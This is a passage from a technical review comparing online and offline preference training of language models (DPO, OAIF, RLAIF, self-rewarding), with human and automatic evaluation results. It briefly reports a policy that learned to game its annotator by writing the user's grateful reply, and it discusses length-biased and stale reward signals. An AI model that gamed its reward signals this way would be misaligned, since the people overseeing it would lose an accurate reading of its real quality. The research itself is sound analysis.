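It also matters which answer in the pair is fresh. Pan and colleagues study a setup in which the winners come from a fixed set, perhaps written by people or a stronger model, while the current policy writes the losers. When β is small, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight, so

gradient of the loss ≈ −(β/2) · ( E[∇ log π(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − E[∇ log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

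The losers' contribution to the gradient averages to zero. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so pushing down each answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no net effect. This leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the winners. The next term in the approximation adds a KL penalty.

Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model started at 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically scored conversation test that corrects for length. On one dataset, it reached 19.0 with fresh losers and 18.7 with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same winners. On a larger dataset, the scores were 37.6 and 35.8. The two methods differed by less than a point on four other benchmarks. These results fit the approximation well, though the 1.8-point gap on the larger dataset suggests that the losers may contribute something.

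OAIF differs because both answers are fresh. Pan and colleagues do not analyse this case, but the same algebra applies. Before the annotator chooses, both answers are ordinary samples from the policy, so the winners' average gradient must be the negative of the losers', and the update again amounts to imitating the winners. But in OAIF each winner is the better of two current answers, so the winners improve as the policy does, while the quality of a fixed set does not change. A fixed set from a much stronger model could still be better training data.

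### What the stop-gradient leaves out

*SAIL* includes a sampling term that steers the policy towards pairs it already ranks as the annotator does. OAIF's stop-gradient drops this term. Ding and colleagues count the omission as a bias because they want to minimise the preference loss over the policy's own answers, which change as the policy changes.

Omitting the sampling term looks less serious if the aim is a higher true reward. Shi and colleagues show that the stop-gradient version, with their adjusted sampler, closely follows the gradient of the policy's true value when the policy's implied reward is already close to the true one. The match between the *h*² term and the KL penalty also depends on treating the samples as fixed. Including the sampling term could lower the loss partly by steering the policy towards pairs that are easy to rank, without improving the answers.

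### Correcting a biased annotator

Fresh samples do nothing about systematic errors in the labels. If an annotator favours long summaries, a million of its labels teach that preference more reliably than a thousand. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose correcting a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. Their debiased version of DPO has the annotator label the human-labelled pairs too, and then computes

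corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of *w* · (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average is over the human-labelled pairs. Where the human's and the annotator's labels agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it equals −β*h*, with *h* measured towards the annotator's choice. Subtracting it therefore penalises the policy for favouring an answer that the human rejected. The weight *w* adjusts for the two sets of pairs coming from different models, as in importance weighting.

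Xia and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy's reward can fall short of the ideal. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, the same distribution of prompts in both datasets, a policy class that can represent the ideal solution, and enough overlap between the two sets of answers. The part of the bound that comes from human labelling depends on how often the annotator disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed for the same bound.

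This method uses a fixed set of AI-labelled pairs, so it is offline. A second method, based on IPO, is closer to OAIF because the annotator compares fresh answers from the policy with answers from the baseline at each step. A fixed human-labelled set then corrects the estimated win rate, using weights that compare the current policy with the source of the human-labelled pairs. The guarantee holds even if the annotator stays biased, provided the weights are accurate. But the weights become more extreme as the policy moves away from that source, so the correction is itself subject to distribution shift. The guarantee also assumes uncapped weights, whereas the experiments keep them between 0.8 and 1.25, so the correction can adapt only slightly to the changing policy.

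On TL;DR, Xia and colleagues used a small annotator with an added bias towards length, whose labels matched the target labels 63% of the time. With target labels for a fifth of the data, the debiased DPO policy beat the reference summaries 74.6% of the time, against 71.8% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels. The online method reached 69.8%, against 65.6% for uncorrected online IPO. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels in place of people and also judged the results. When a GPT model judged instead, the online method's advantage disappeared, at 67.0% against 67.7%. The corrections can move a policy towards a chosen labeller's preferences, but these summarisation results do not show how well they work with human labels.

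### The guarantee for self-rewarding

Self-judging removes the outside annotator altogether. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a guarantee for repeated rounds of it, but with a particular reward. Throughout their analysis, an answer's reward is the log-probability that the policy itself gives it:

*r*ₜ(*y* | *x*) = log πₜ(*y* | *x*)

Each round trains a new policy to increase this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the exact solution squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. For three answers, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5% after one round, and 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2% after two. With more rounds, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

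The guarantee concerns the same kind of confidence. It limits the share of prompts on which the final policy gives *its own* most likely answer a probability below a chosen threshold, so a policy that confidently repeats a falsehood can satisfy it.

Fu and colleagues also argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Their bound is proportional to

1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)

Here *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of samples per round. κ₀ is the average of one divided by the starting policy's top-answer probability, and *c* is the lowest top-answer probability on any prompt in any round, including the start. κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, so the term that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the term that remains, and extra rounds can at most halve the expression.

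A prompted verdict differs from a log-probability because the annotator compares two answers under written instructions. A model might give a common misconception as its most likely answer, yet choose the correct answer when it sees both. Its verdict might also suffer from position bias, which cannot affect the log-probability of a single answer. Fu and colleagues' proof depends on the log-probability reward, so it does not show whether self-judging with prompted verdicts, as in many self-rewarding experiments, will help.

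### Predictions that experiments can test

If drift hurts offline training, online and offline runs that start with pairs from the SFT baseline should perform about equally well at first. A gap should then open as the policy moves away from the baseline, and it should be larger at low β. Importance weighting should close part of the gap. If the limits of the policy matter, as in Shi and colleagues' example, larger policies should tend to gain less from fresh samples.

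Pan and colleagues' analysis implies that replacing only the stored losers with fresh samples should add little beyond supervised fine-tuning on the stored winners. Fresh winners should help most when they are at least as good as the stored ones, so training on a stored dataset from a much stronger model could match or beat OAIF.

If the annotator is biased, the policy's win rate should instead keep rising according to that annotator while levelling off or falling with human raters. An evaluation that uses the same annotator as its judge could miss this, so the most informative test of OAIF is whether people prefer the resulting answers.

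## What human raters found on summarisation and dialogue

In human ratings, policies trained with OAIF beat offline-trained ones by a wide margin. Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Three raters, working independently, saw the answers side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Guo and colleagues compared the models by average score, and repeated the test on the summaries with IPO and SLiC in place of DPO.

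| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

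Online DPO's lead is more moderate in scores than in win rates. On summaries, it is 0.49 points on a five-point scale. If the average score decides each item, a one-point preference by a single rater turns a tie into a win, so a policy that is usually a little better can win most comparisons.

Offline DPO won a fifth of the items in helpful dialogue, the least one-sided task. This is also the task for which Guo and colleagues give the SFT baseline's score, 3.19. Offline DPO improved on that score by 0.25 points and online DPO by 0.89.

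The choice of loss mattered less online than offline. The three online policies scored between 3.84 and 3.95 on summaries, while the offline ones ranged from 2.93 to 3.46. Online IPO beat offline IPO by a wide margin mostly because offline IPO did so badly.

### How many items lie behind the percentages

Guo and colleagues do not say how many items the raters judged, but the percentages, reported to two decimal places, narrow it down. For DPO on summarisation, 63.74% wins, 28.57% ties and 7.69% losses match 58, 26 and 7 out of 91 items. The other rows fit similarly small totals. These counts are inferred, and multiples of them would fit equally well.

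They are enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If *w* is the share of wins, *l* the share of losses and *n* the number of items, the lead is *w* − *l*, and its standard error is

√( [*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²] / *n* )

For DPO on summaries, the lead is 56 percentage points with a standard error of 6.6, so the 95% interval is about 43 to 69 points.

| Task and loss | Inferred wins, ties, losses | Lead (points) | 95% interval |
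|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 58, 26, 7 of 91 | 56 | 43 to 69 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58, 21, 20 of 99 | 38 | 23 to 54 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 47, 28, 3 of 78 | 56 | 44 to 69 |
| Summaries, IPO | 35, 17, 2 of 54 | 61 | 46 to 76 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 45, 17, 1 of 63 | 70 | 58 to 82 |

The helpful-dialogue row is the least certain. Its percentages fit 99 items only after rounding to one decimal, but they fit 500 items exactly. If the sample was 500 items, the interval would narrow to about 31 to 45 points.

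The raters judged few items, but chance in which items were chosen is unlikely to explain any of the five leads. There are too few items to show which loss gains most from fresh samples, since the intervals for DPO, IPO and SLiC overlap. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because the raters judged only one selected policy per method. A second run with a different random seed might have produced a better or worse policy.

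### Four policies side by side

Guo and colleagues also had raters choose among summaries from four policies at once. Raters preferred online DPO on 58% of items, offline DPO on 7%, RLHF on 6% and RLAIF on 3%, and the remaining 26% were ties. The results for offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF are too close to rank those three methods.

RLHF and RLAIF did poorly even though both train on fresh answers. Their reward models learned from stored answers, which is why RLHF did no better than offline DPO in Shi and colleagues' three-answer example. The raters' scores follow the same pattern, with 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for offline DPO. Generating new answers seems to have helped little when a reward model trained on stored ones scored them.

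PaLM 2-L supplied the labels for both RLAIF and online DPO, so AI labels alone cannot explain online DPO's success. But besides the age of the reward model's training data, the methods also differ in that RLAIF passes the labels through a much smaller model and uses a different learning algorithm.

### Human labels against AI labels

Lee and colleagues ran the other main human evaluation, which isolates the effect of the label source much better. They trained two reward models on the same stored pairs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2-L, then ran the same reinforcement learning against each. The two setups were closely but not perfectly matched, because the AI labels were soft (probabilities rather than a single choice) and, on summaries, the reward models started from different checkpoints, each chosen because it gave higher accuracy.

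Lee and colleagues had raters rank the answers to each prompt from best to worst, without ties, and used the rankings to calculate a win rate for each pair of policies. Across all their evaluations, they collected about 2,000 sets of answers, and three people judged each set.

Raters preferred RLAIF summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time; for RLHF, the figure was 73%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for RLAIF and 64% for RLHF. The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant on either task. In direct comparisons, raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. They also preferred RLAIF summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time; for RLHF, the figure was 80%.

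On harmless dialogue, by contrast, the AI labels produced a significantly better policy than the human labels. Raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the replies, because many were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 64% of the SFT baseline's replies harmless, 76% of RLHF's and 88% of RLAIF's.

Lee and colleagues read through the summaries because systems with similar win rates can have different faults. RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as stating that a poster was 20 years old when the post gave no age. RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, and several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the posts asked no such question. Annotators ranked 70 pairs blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the differences were not significant.

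Training a reward model on both human and AI labels did not improve on using human labels alone. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with only human labels in the same evaluation.

### Live feedback with the same annotator

Two more of Lee and colleagues' policies are relevant to whether feedback should come directly from the annotator. For both, the annotator was the extra-small PaLM 2 model, which was the same size as the policy. In *same-size RLAIF*, the annotator labelled the stored pairs and a reward model learned from those labels. In direct RLAIF, the annotator scored the policy's fresh answers throughout training.

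Human raters preferred same-size RLAIF to the SFT baseline on 68% of summaries, and direct RLAIF to the baseline on 74%. When raters compared the two RLAIF methods, they preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, significantly more than 50%. On helpful dialogue, they preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 66% of the time, although the annotator was the same checkpoint the policy started from.

Of the human-rated comparisons, this one comes closest to testing live feedback with everything else fixed. The starting policy, annotator model and learning algorithm are the same, and only the reward differs, though it does so in three ways. Direct RLAIF avoids a stale reward model, avoids the errors made in training one, and asks the annotator for scores instead of comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first two differences both contributed.

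Lee and colleagues' 60% is also much lower than the win rates in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where raters could declare ties. With ties split evenly, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO was 78% on summaries, 69% on helpful dialogue and 78% on harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues used a weaker annotator, which may explain part of the difference. They also compared against a policy that had trained on fresh answers, which offline DPO had not.

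### Longer answers

Length could explain some of these wins. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, summaries averaged 132 characters for the SFT baseline, 161 for RLHF and 164 for RLAIF.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( *a* + *b* · length of A / length of B )

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. Setting the length ratio to 1 then gives an estimated win rate for answers of equal length.

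| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected | Helpful dialogue | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% | – | – |

Correcting for length reduces RLAIF's lead over an even split on summaries from 21 points to 9, so more than half of the apparent improvement is associated with length. The correction makes little difference on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, it slightly raises the harmless rate, from 88% to 91% for RLAIF and from 76% to 78% for RLHF.

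The corrected figures are not simply the true ones, because the regression removes a real benefit of length along with any unthinking preference for it. A longer summary can cover more of the post, which is part of what makes a summary good. Lee and colleagues also caution that the method assumes the regression has correctly captured the relationship between length and preference.

The corrected win rate is also not very stable. In the evaluation of mixed labels, RLHF beat the SFT baseline 74% of the time before correction and 67% after it, compared with 73% and 61% in the main evaluation. In another evaluation, an RLAIF policy trained with the same annotator prompt as the main RLAIF policy scored 67% before correction and 63% after it, compared with 71% and 59% for the main policy. Differences of four to six points between corrected win rates therefore mean little.

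Lee and colleagues also tested a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the baseline after they corrected for length. They left it out of their main results, so the three tasks they report are ones where preference training is known to work.

Guo and colleagues found that OAIF also made answers significantly longer. They sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and plotted the average human score for each group. Among summaries of similar length, online DPO scored higher than offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF. On helpful dialogue, policies trained with an annotator that favoured short replies still scored above the SFT baseline.

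A weakness of grouping summaries by length is that each group mixes summaries of different posts. A policy that usually writes long summaries may write short ones only for simple posts, which are easier to summarise well. Lee and colleagues' regression avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same post. Guo and colleagues don't report a corrected win rate, but with a correction as large as the 12 points for RLAIF, online DPO would still win about two-thirds of its comparisons with offline DPO, counting each tie as half a win. The correction could be larger if online DPO's summaries were even longer.

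### Two changes at once

Guo and colleagues' results are hard to interpret mainly because the online and offline policies learned from answers that differed in both their source and their annotator.

| | Stored answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | Offline DPO | – |
| **AI labels** | – | Online DPO |

The two setups that raters compared differed in both how fresh the training answers were and where the labels came from. Online DPO could have won because it trained on fresh answers, because PaLM 2-L's labels were better to learn from than the human ones, or for both reasons.

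Filling one of the empty cells, fresh answers with human labels, would require people to label hundreds of thousands of pairs during training. The other would have been easy to fill, because PaLM 2-L could have relabelled the stored pairs once for offline DPO to train on.

On summaries and helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF when PaLM 2-L's labels replaced human labels on the same stored pairs. The source of the labels therefore probably doesn't explain most of online DPO's lead on these tasks. This assumes that the result also holds for DPO, which it may not. A reward model averages over many noisy labels before it is used to train the policy, whereas DPO trains the policy on each label directly, so cleaner labels could matter more to DPO.

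*RLTHF* (2025) compares human and AI labels using offline DPO. Models trained on human labels had win rates of 60.2% on TL;DR and 55.7% on the Anthropic dialogues, while those trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o had 59.2% and 49.2%. AI labels were therefore no better than human ones on summaries and worse on dialogue. The models differ from Guo and colleagues', so this is only a loose substitute for the comparison missing from their study, but it points the same way.

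On harmless dialogue, however, Lee and colleagues raised the share of harmless replies by 12 percentage points just by replacing human labels with a model's, without using fresher answers. Part of online DPO's lead on this task may well have the same cause. Guo and colleagues also asked their annotator to choose the reply that was both helpful and harmless, and to put harmlessness first. The crowdworkers who labelled the stored dialogues had only picked the more harmful reply. The two policies were in effect trained towards different goals, and the annotator's goal was closer to what most people would call a good answer.

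The annotator's instructions gave the online policy a further advantage. In early experiments on helpfulness, the policy learned to continue the conversation by writing the user's grateful reply. Guo and colleagues then added a line telling the annotator to treat such answers as unhelpful, a correction they could not make to the stored human labels.

Online DPO's large lead in human ratings depended on a strong annotator as well as fresh answers. With the weaker PaLM 2-XS as annotator, its summaries scored 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46.

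The amount of data also differed. At 128 prompts per step, 3,500 steps of offline DPO go through the 92,000 stored summary pairs almost five times. Online DPO gets a new pair each time, even when the prompt repeats. A larger stored dataset might therefore have narrowed the gap without any fresh answers.

### Checkpoints, raters and models

Both groups chose which checkpoint of each policy to show the raters. Guo and colleagues selected the best online and offline checkpoints by inspecting answers and by using Gemini Pro to judge how often each checkpoint beat the SFT baseline. This was fair to offline DPO, because raters saw it near its best. Its automatic score on summaries dropped sharply at around step 3,500, but that drop does not explain the result. Selecting with Gemini Pro could still have excluded a checkpoint that people would have preferred, and that risk may be greater for a policy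 trained on human labels than for one trained on another language model's preferences.

For each policy, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare each checkpoint's answers with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples. They used the same procedure for RLHF and RLAIF, so it should not favour either.

Guo and colleagues do not report how much their raters agreed. Lee and colleagues report Kendall's *W* of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means that every rater gave the same ranking. With three raters, random rankings would average about 0.33. This range corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between two raters, which is moderate agreement. Such disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

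It also affects the significance tests. Lee and colleagues found that the three-point difference between RLAIF and same-size RLAIF, 71% against 68%, had a p-value of 0.07. That implies roughly 1,500 judgements behind each percentage, though because of rounding the number could be anywhere from about 900 to 3,500. If the test counted three raters' judgements of the same answers as independent, it somewhat understated the uncertainty.

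Every policy in these human evaluations was the extra-small version of PaLM 2, which dates from 2023 and is now old. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not carry over to larger policies, because good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. Annotators have also improved a great deal, so it is hard to predict whether the method would work better or worse with stronger models. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the evaluations don't show how the policies would handle unfamiliar requests.

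### Human ratings since 2024

Few researchers have published human-rated comparisons of online and offline preference training in 2025 and 2026, and none of the studies described here repeats Guo and colleagues' test with a language model annotator.

The nearest study is *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), which used open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared offline DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on fresh answers. PPO used a reward model here, so the comparison tests RLHF, not OAIF. Two raters judged 200 items per task against answers from a strong language model, and a further step settled disagreements.

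| Training | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| Offline DPO | 60.5% | 64.7% |
| PPO | 63.7% | 67.9% |

PPO leads by 3.2 points on both tasks. With 200 items, each win rate is uncertain by about 6.5 points either way, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Not all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 200, so the scoring either averaged some results or left out some items. A small or absent advantage for PPO would fit the four-way test, where RLHF and offline DPO performed about equally.

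The largest recent evidence from people comes from Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The team started two training runs from the same checkpoint, one with prompts from conversations with the latest model and one with prompts from earlier versions, and released both resulting models to randomly chosen users. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much active users engage) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how often users engage at all).

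Both models learned from fresh answers, so the test concerns fresh *prompts*. Guo and colleagues had said their experiments did not cover this kind of shift in prompts. Engagement is also a questionable measure of quality, since people may spend more time with a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with better answers.

The same project measured how quickly a reward model loses accuracy. Nie and colleagues trained one on human comparisons collected up to September 2024. It matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on its latest batch, but only 56% to 58% on three batches from the following months. A model retrained on data up to the end of December reached 74.2% on the newest batch. The prompts changed between batches as well as the answers, so the drop is not due to changes in the policy alone. Even so, the human labels show that a reward model can become almost uninformative within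 weeks.

In a separate user test, GRPO gave 1.5% higher engagement breadth than online DPO when both started from the same checkpoint and used the same training data. Nie and colleagues think GRPO benefits from using the scores of all the generated answers, while DPO uses only a winner and a loser.

Other studies have people rate the trained models but include no offline preference training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), raters' preference for a self-judging model over the SFT baseline grew with each training round. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert raters compared a model trained with reinforcement learning to the model it started from on 150 prompts, without knowing which was which. Comparisons with the starting model can show that people prefer the model after training on fresh answers, but training on a stored dataset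 might have improved it too.

Human judgements are scarce partly because they are expensive. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a preference model as an explicit substitute for them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) scores its models with a reward model treated as the true standard, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a language model judge separate from the annotator.

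Sometimes people check the labels instead of the trained models. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, had GPT-4o label pairs of replies to people seeking counselling, then asked two psychotherapists to judge 200 of the pairs. One therapist agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. GPT-4o also compared the trained policies' replies with its own. The policy trained with offline DPO won 72.9% of the time, and a version trained in rounds on its own answers won 87.0%. With replies limited to a similar length, the figures were 49.3% and 77.0%, so length does not explain the gap between the two policies. But the therapists' agreement with GPT-4o on stored replies might not extend to replies from a policy trained to satisfy its criteria.

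In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), four authors rated 150 examples without seeing the models' names. Their ranking mostly matched an automatic judge's, except that they placed a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter reward model second to last, well below where the judge had put it.

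## Automatically scored experiments that separate the causes

Human raters have compared only a few finished policies, too few to show where OAIF's gains come from. The gains could come from fresh samples, better labels, or having a separate model of preferences, since offline DPO has only the reward implied by its own policy. Automatic judges are cheap enough to use on many checkpoints, so researchers can vary these factors more systematically.

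Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro to track how often each policy beat the SFT baseline on TL;DR during training. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising and was ahead after 4,000 steps. Before the drop, the stored human-labelled pairs had worked at least as well as fresh ones. That fits the theoretical prediction that a gap opens only once the policy has moved. But by then offline DPO had also made several passes through its stored pairs, which could produce a similar drop through memorisation, so the curves don't show whether memorisation or distribution shift was responsible. The curves looked much the same with PaLM 2-L as the judge, but this is a weak check because PaLM 2-L was also the annotator.

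In the control described earlier, online DPO did much worse with labels from RLAIF's reward model than with OAIF's labels, so fresh samples alone cannot explain OAIF's lead. The control did not include an offline policy trained on labels from the same source, which would show how much fresh samples add when the labeller stays the same.

### The same preference data, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave both kinds of training the same preference data. Their setup relies on preference models, which read a prompt and two answers and predict which answer is better:

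1. Train an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on an existing dataset of comparisons.
2. Relabel the stored pairs with the gold model, whose judgements now count as the truth.
3. For offline training, train the policy on the relabelled pairs with IPO.
4. For online training, fit a smaller "proxy" preference model to the same relabelled pairs, then use it to label fresh samples from the policy, again with IPO.

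The policy and the proxy both have 770 million parameters. The proxy is trained only on gold labels that the offline policy is also trained on, so online training has no extra information about the gold model's preferences. This is a reason to expect online and offline training to perform equally well.

Tang and colleagues measured how often each checkpoint beat a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was a policy trained online with labels directly from the gold model. They plotted each win rate against the checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT baseline, so that methods could be compared at equal divergence. Otherwise, one method might look better just because it had moved further from the baseline.

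On all four datasets (TL;DR, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena), win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference in peaks was larger on TL;DR and helpful dialogue than on the other two. Tuning probably doesn't explain online training's advantage, because the online runs used one group of settings throughout, while the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths.

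The online policies also got worse eventually. Tang and colleagues tracked the proxy's accuracy on the policy's latest answers, which Guo and colleagues' control did not measure, and found that this accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the stored data. This is direct evidence that preference models go stale, and it may partly explain why the online curves turn down.

### Five explanations for the gap

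Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the online advantage. The simplest is coverage, meaning that online training might just include a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting policy receives the same updates. Shuffling them keeps the data the same, but the policy then trains on answers from late in the run before it has learned to write anything like them.

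The shuffled runs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. Coverage alone is therefore not enough in most cases. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavier shuffling did. The pairs seem to need to be roughly on-policy when the policy trains on them, though some delay is acceptable.

Another explanation is that the stored answers are too poor. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT baseline, and had the gold model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the baseline and ended up far worse than the policy that wrote them. Pairs with one answer from the baseline and one from an early online checkpoint worked much better, about as well as the original dataset, so closeness to the starting policy helped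 more than answer quality.

Unlike imitation of the winners, preference training can make them less likely, because its loss depends only on *h*, the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +2 for the winner and −1 for the loser gave *h* = 3. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 also give *h* = 3, although the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the winner than the baseline was. The stored winners became less likely in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, most of all in the offline ones.

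A third possible explanation is that the proxy is better than the offline policy at telling good answers from bad. Proxies reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies, used as classifiers through their implied reward, peaked at around 70%. But policies that classified more accurately did not reliably produce better answers. Online policies produced better answers than offline ones despite classifying the stored pairs at or slightly below chance, and among the offline runs there was little correlation between accuracy and win rate. Better classification might still help when it comes from the model that supplies the labels, which these correlations do not test.

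The pairwise loss could also cause the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, and online training kept its advantage except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so coverage may explain much more of the gap when training imitates winners than when it contrasts them with losers.

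Finally, larger policies might not need fresh samples. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of the three tasks tested. This mildly supports Shi and colleagues' theory, which suggests that more capable policies should gain less from fresh samples. The experiments used T5 models that were already behind the state of the art in 2024, so I would not extrapolate the trend to current models.

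### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the resampling interval while keeping the labeller fixed. They used DPO to train Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversation and mathematics. For conversation, the prompts came from real chatbot users, and a reward model labelled the pairs. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with a known solution, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer.

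| Answers resampled | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | – |
| Every update (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

The AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates, and Math500 is the percentage of correct answers on a set of competition problems. In both cases, resampling much less often than every step gives most of the benefit. The Math500 scores have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the differences between intervals of 1, 10 and 100 could be noise. On conversation, an interval of 100 made training too unstable to use. There were only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates were enough to use each of them once.

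The offline runs learned from the starting model's own answers, so there was no initial shift. The same reward model or answer checker labelled the pairs in every run. The experiments therefore test the gradual shift more cleanly than Guo and colleagues' comparison, which also changed the labels. They do not test OAIF, though, because none of the runs used a prompted annotator.

In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model, against which DPO measures *h*, whenever they updated the copy that writes answers. An offline run never updates the reference model, so this may have changed along with the interval. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made it more likely that answers would collapse to very short ones and that performance would fall. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh answers may therefore come from updating the reference model.

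### Better use of stored answers

The moving reference matters a great deal. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) first found the usual gap between online and offline training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained online had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the same model trained offline, depending on the loss. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers in both cases, but other models had written the offline ones. They then closed the gap by making two changes to offline training.

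The main change replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, as often as every step. The program copies the policy after computing the loss but before updating the parameters, so the reference is always one update behind. Copying it after the update makes the two models identical, so *h* is zero for every pair, and this version did worse. The other change clips each token's probability ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.5 before it enters the loss, so that no single token can dominate. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, but clipping was necessary to match online training.

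Liu and colleagues derive these changes from prospect theory, a theory of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that fresh samples work because they resemble what people think a model is likely to write. The experiments show that the changes work, but not that they work for this reason. A simpler reading is that the old reference and a few extreme tokens caused some of the harm usually attributed to stored answers.

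The method worked when the starting model already gave the stored answers a fairly high probability, but results were significantly worse on the quarter of the data to which the model gave the lowest probability. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that closeness to the starting policy mattered more than quality. Developers can check this with little compute by measuring the average log-probability of a stored dataset under the SFT baseline before deciding whether to generate fresh samples. For GRPO, the modified offline training ran more than six times as fast as online training.

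### A separate model of preferences

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) emphasizes the preference model more. Its experiments resemble those of Tang and colleagues. A gold reward model relabels Anthropic dialogues, and policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters train on the result, either offline or over three rounds of fresh answers. In the multi-round version, a separate reward model the same size as the policy learns from the stored pairs and labels the new answers.

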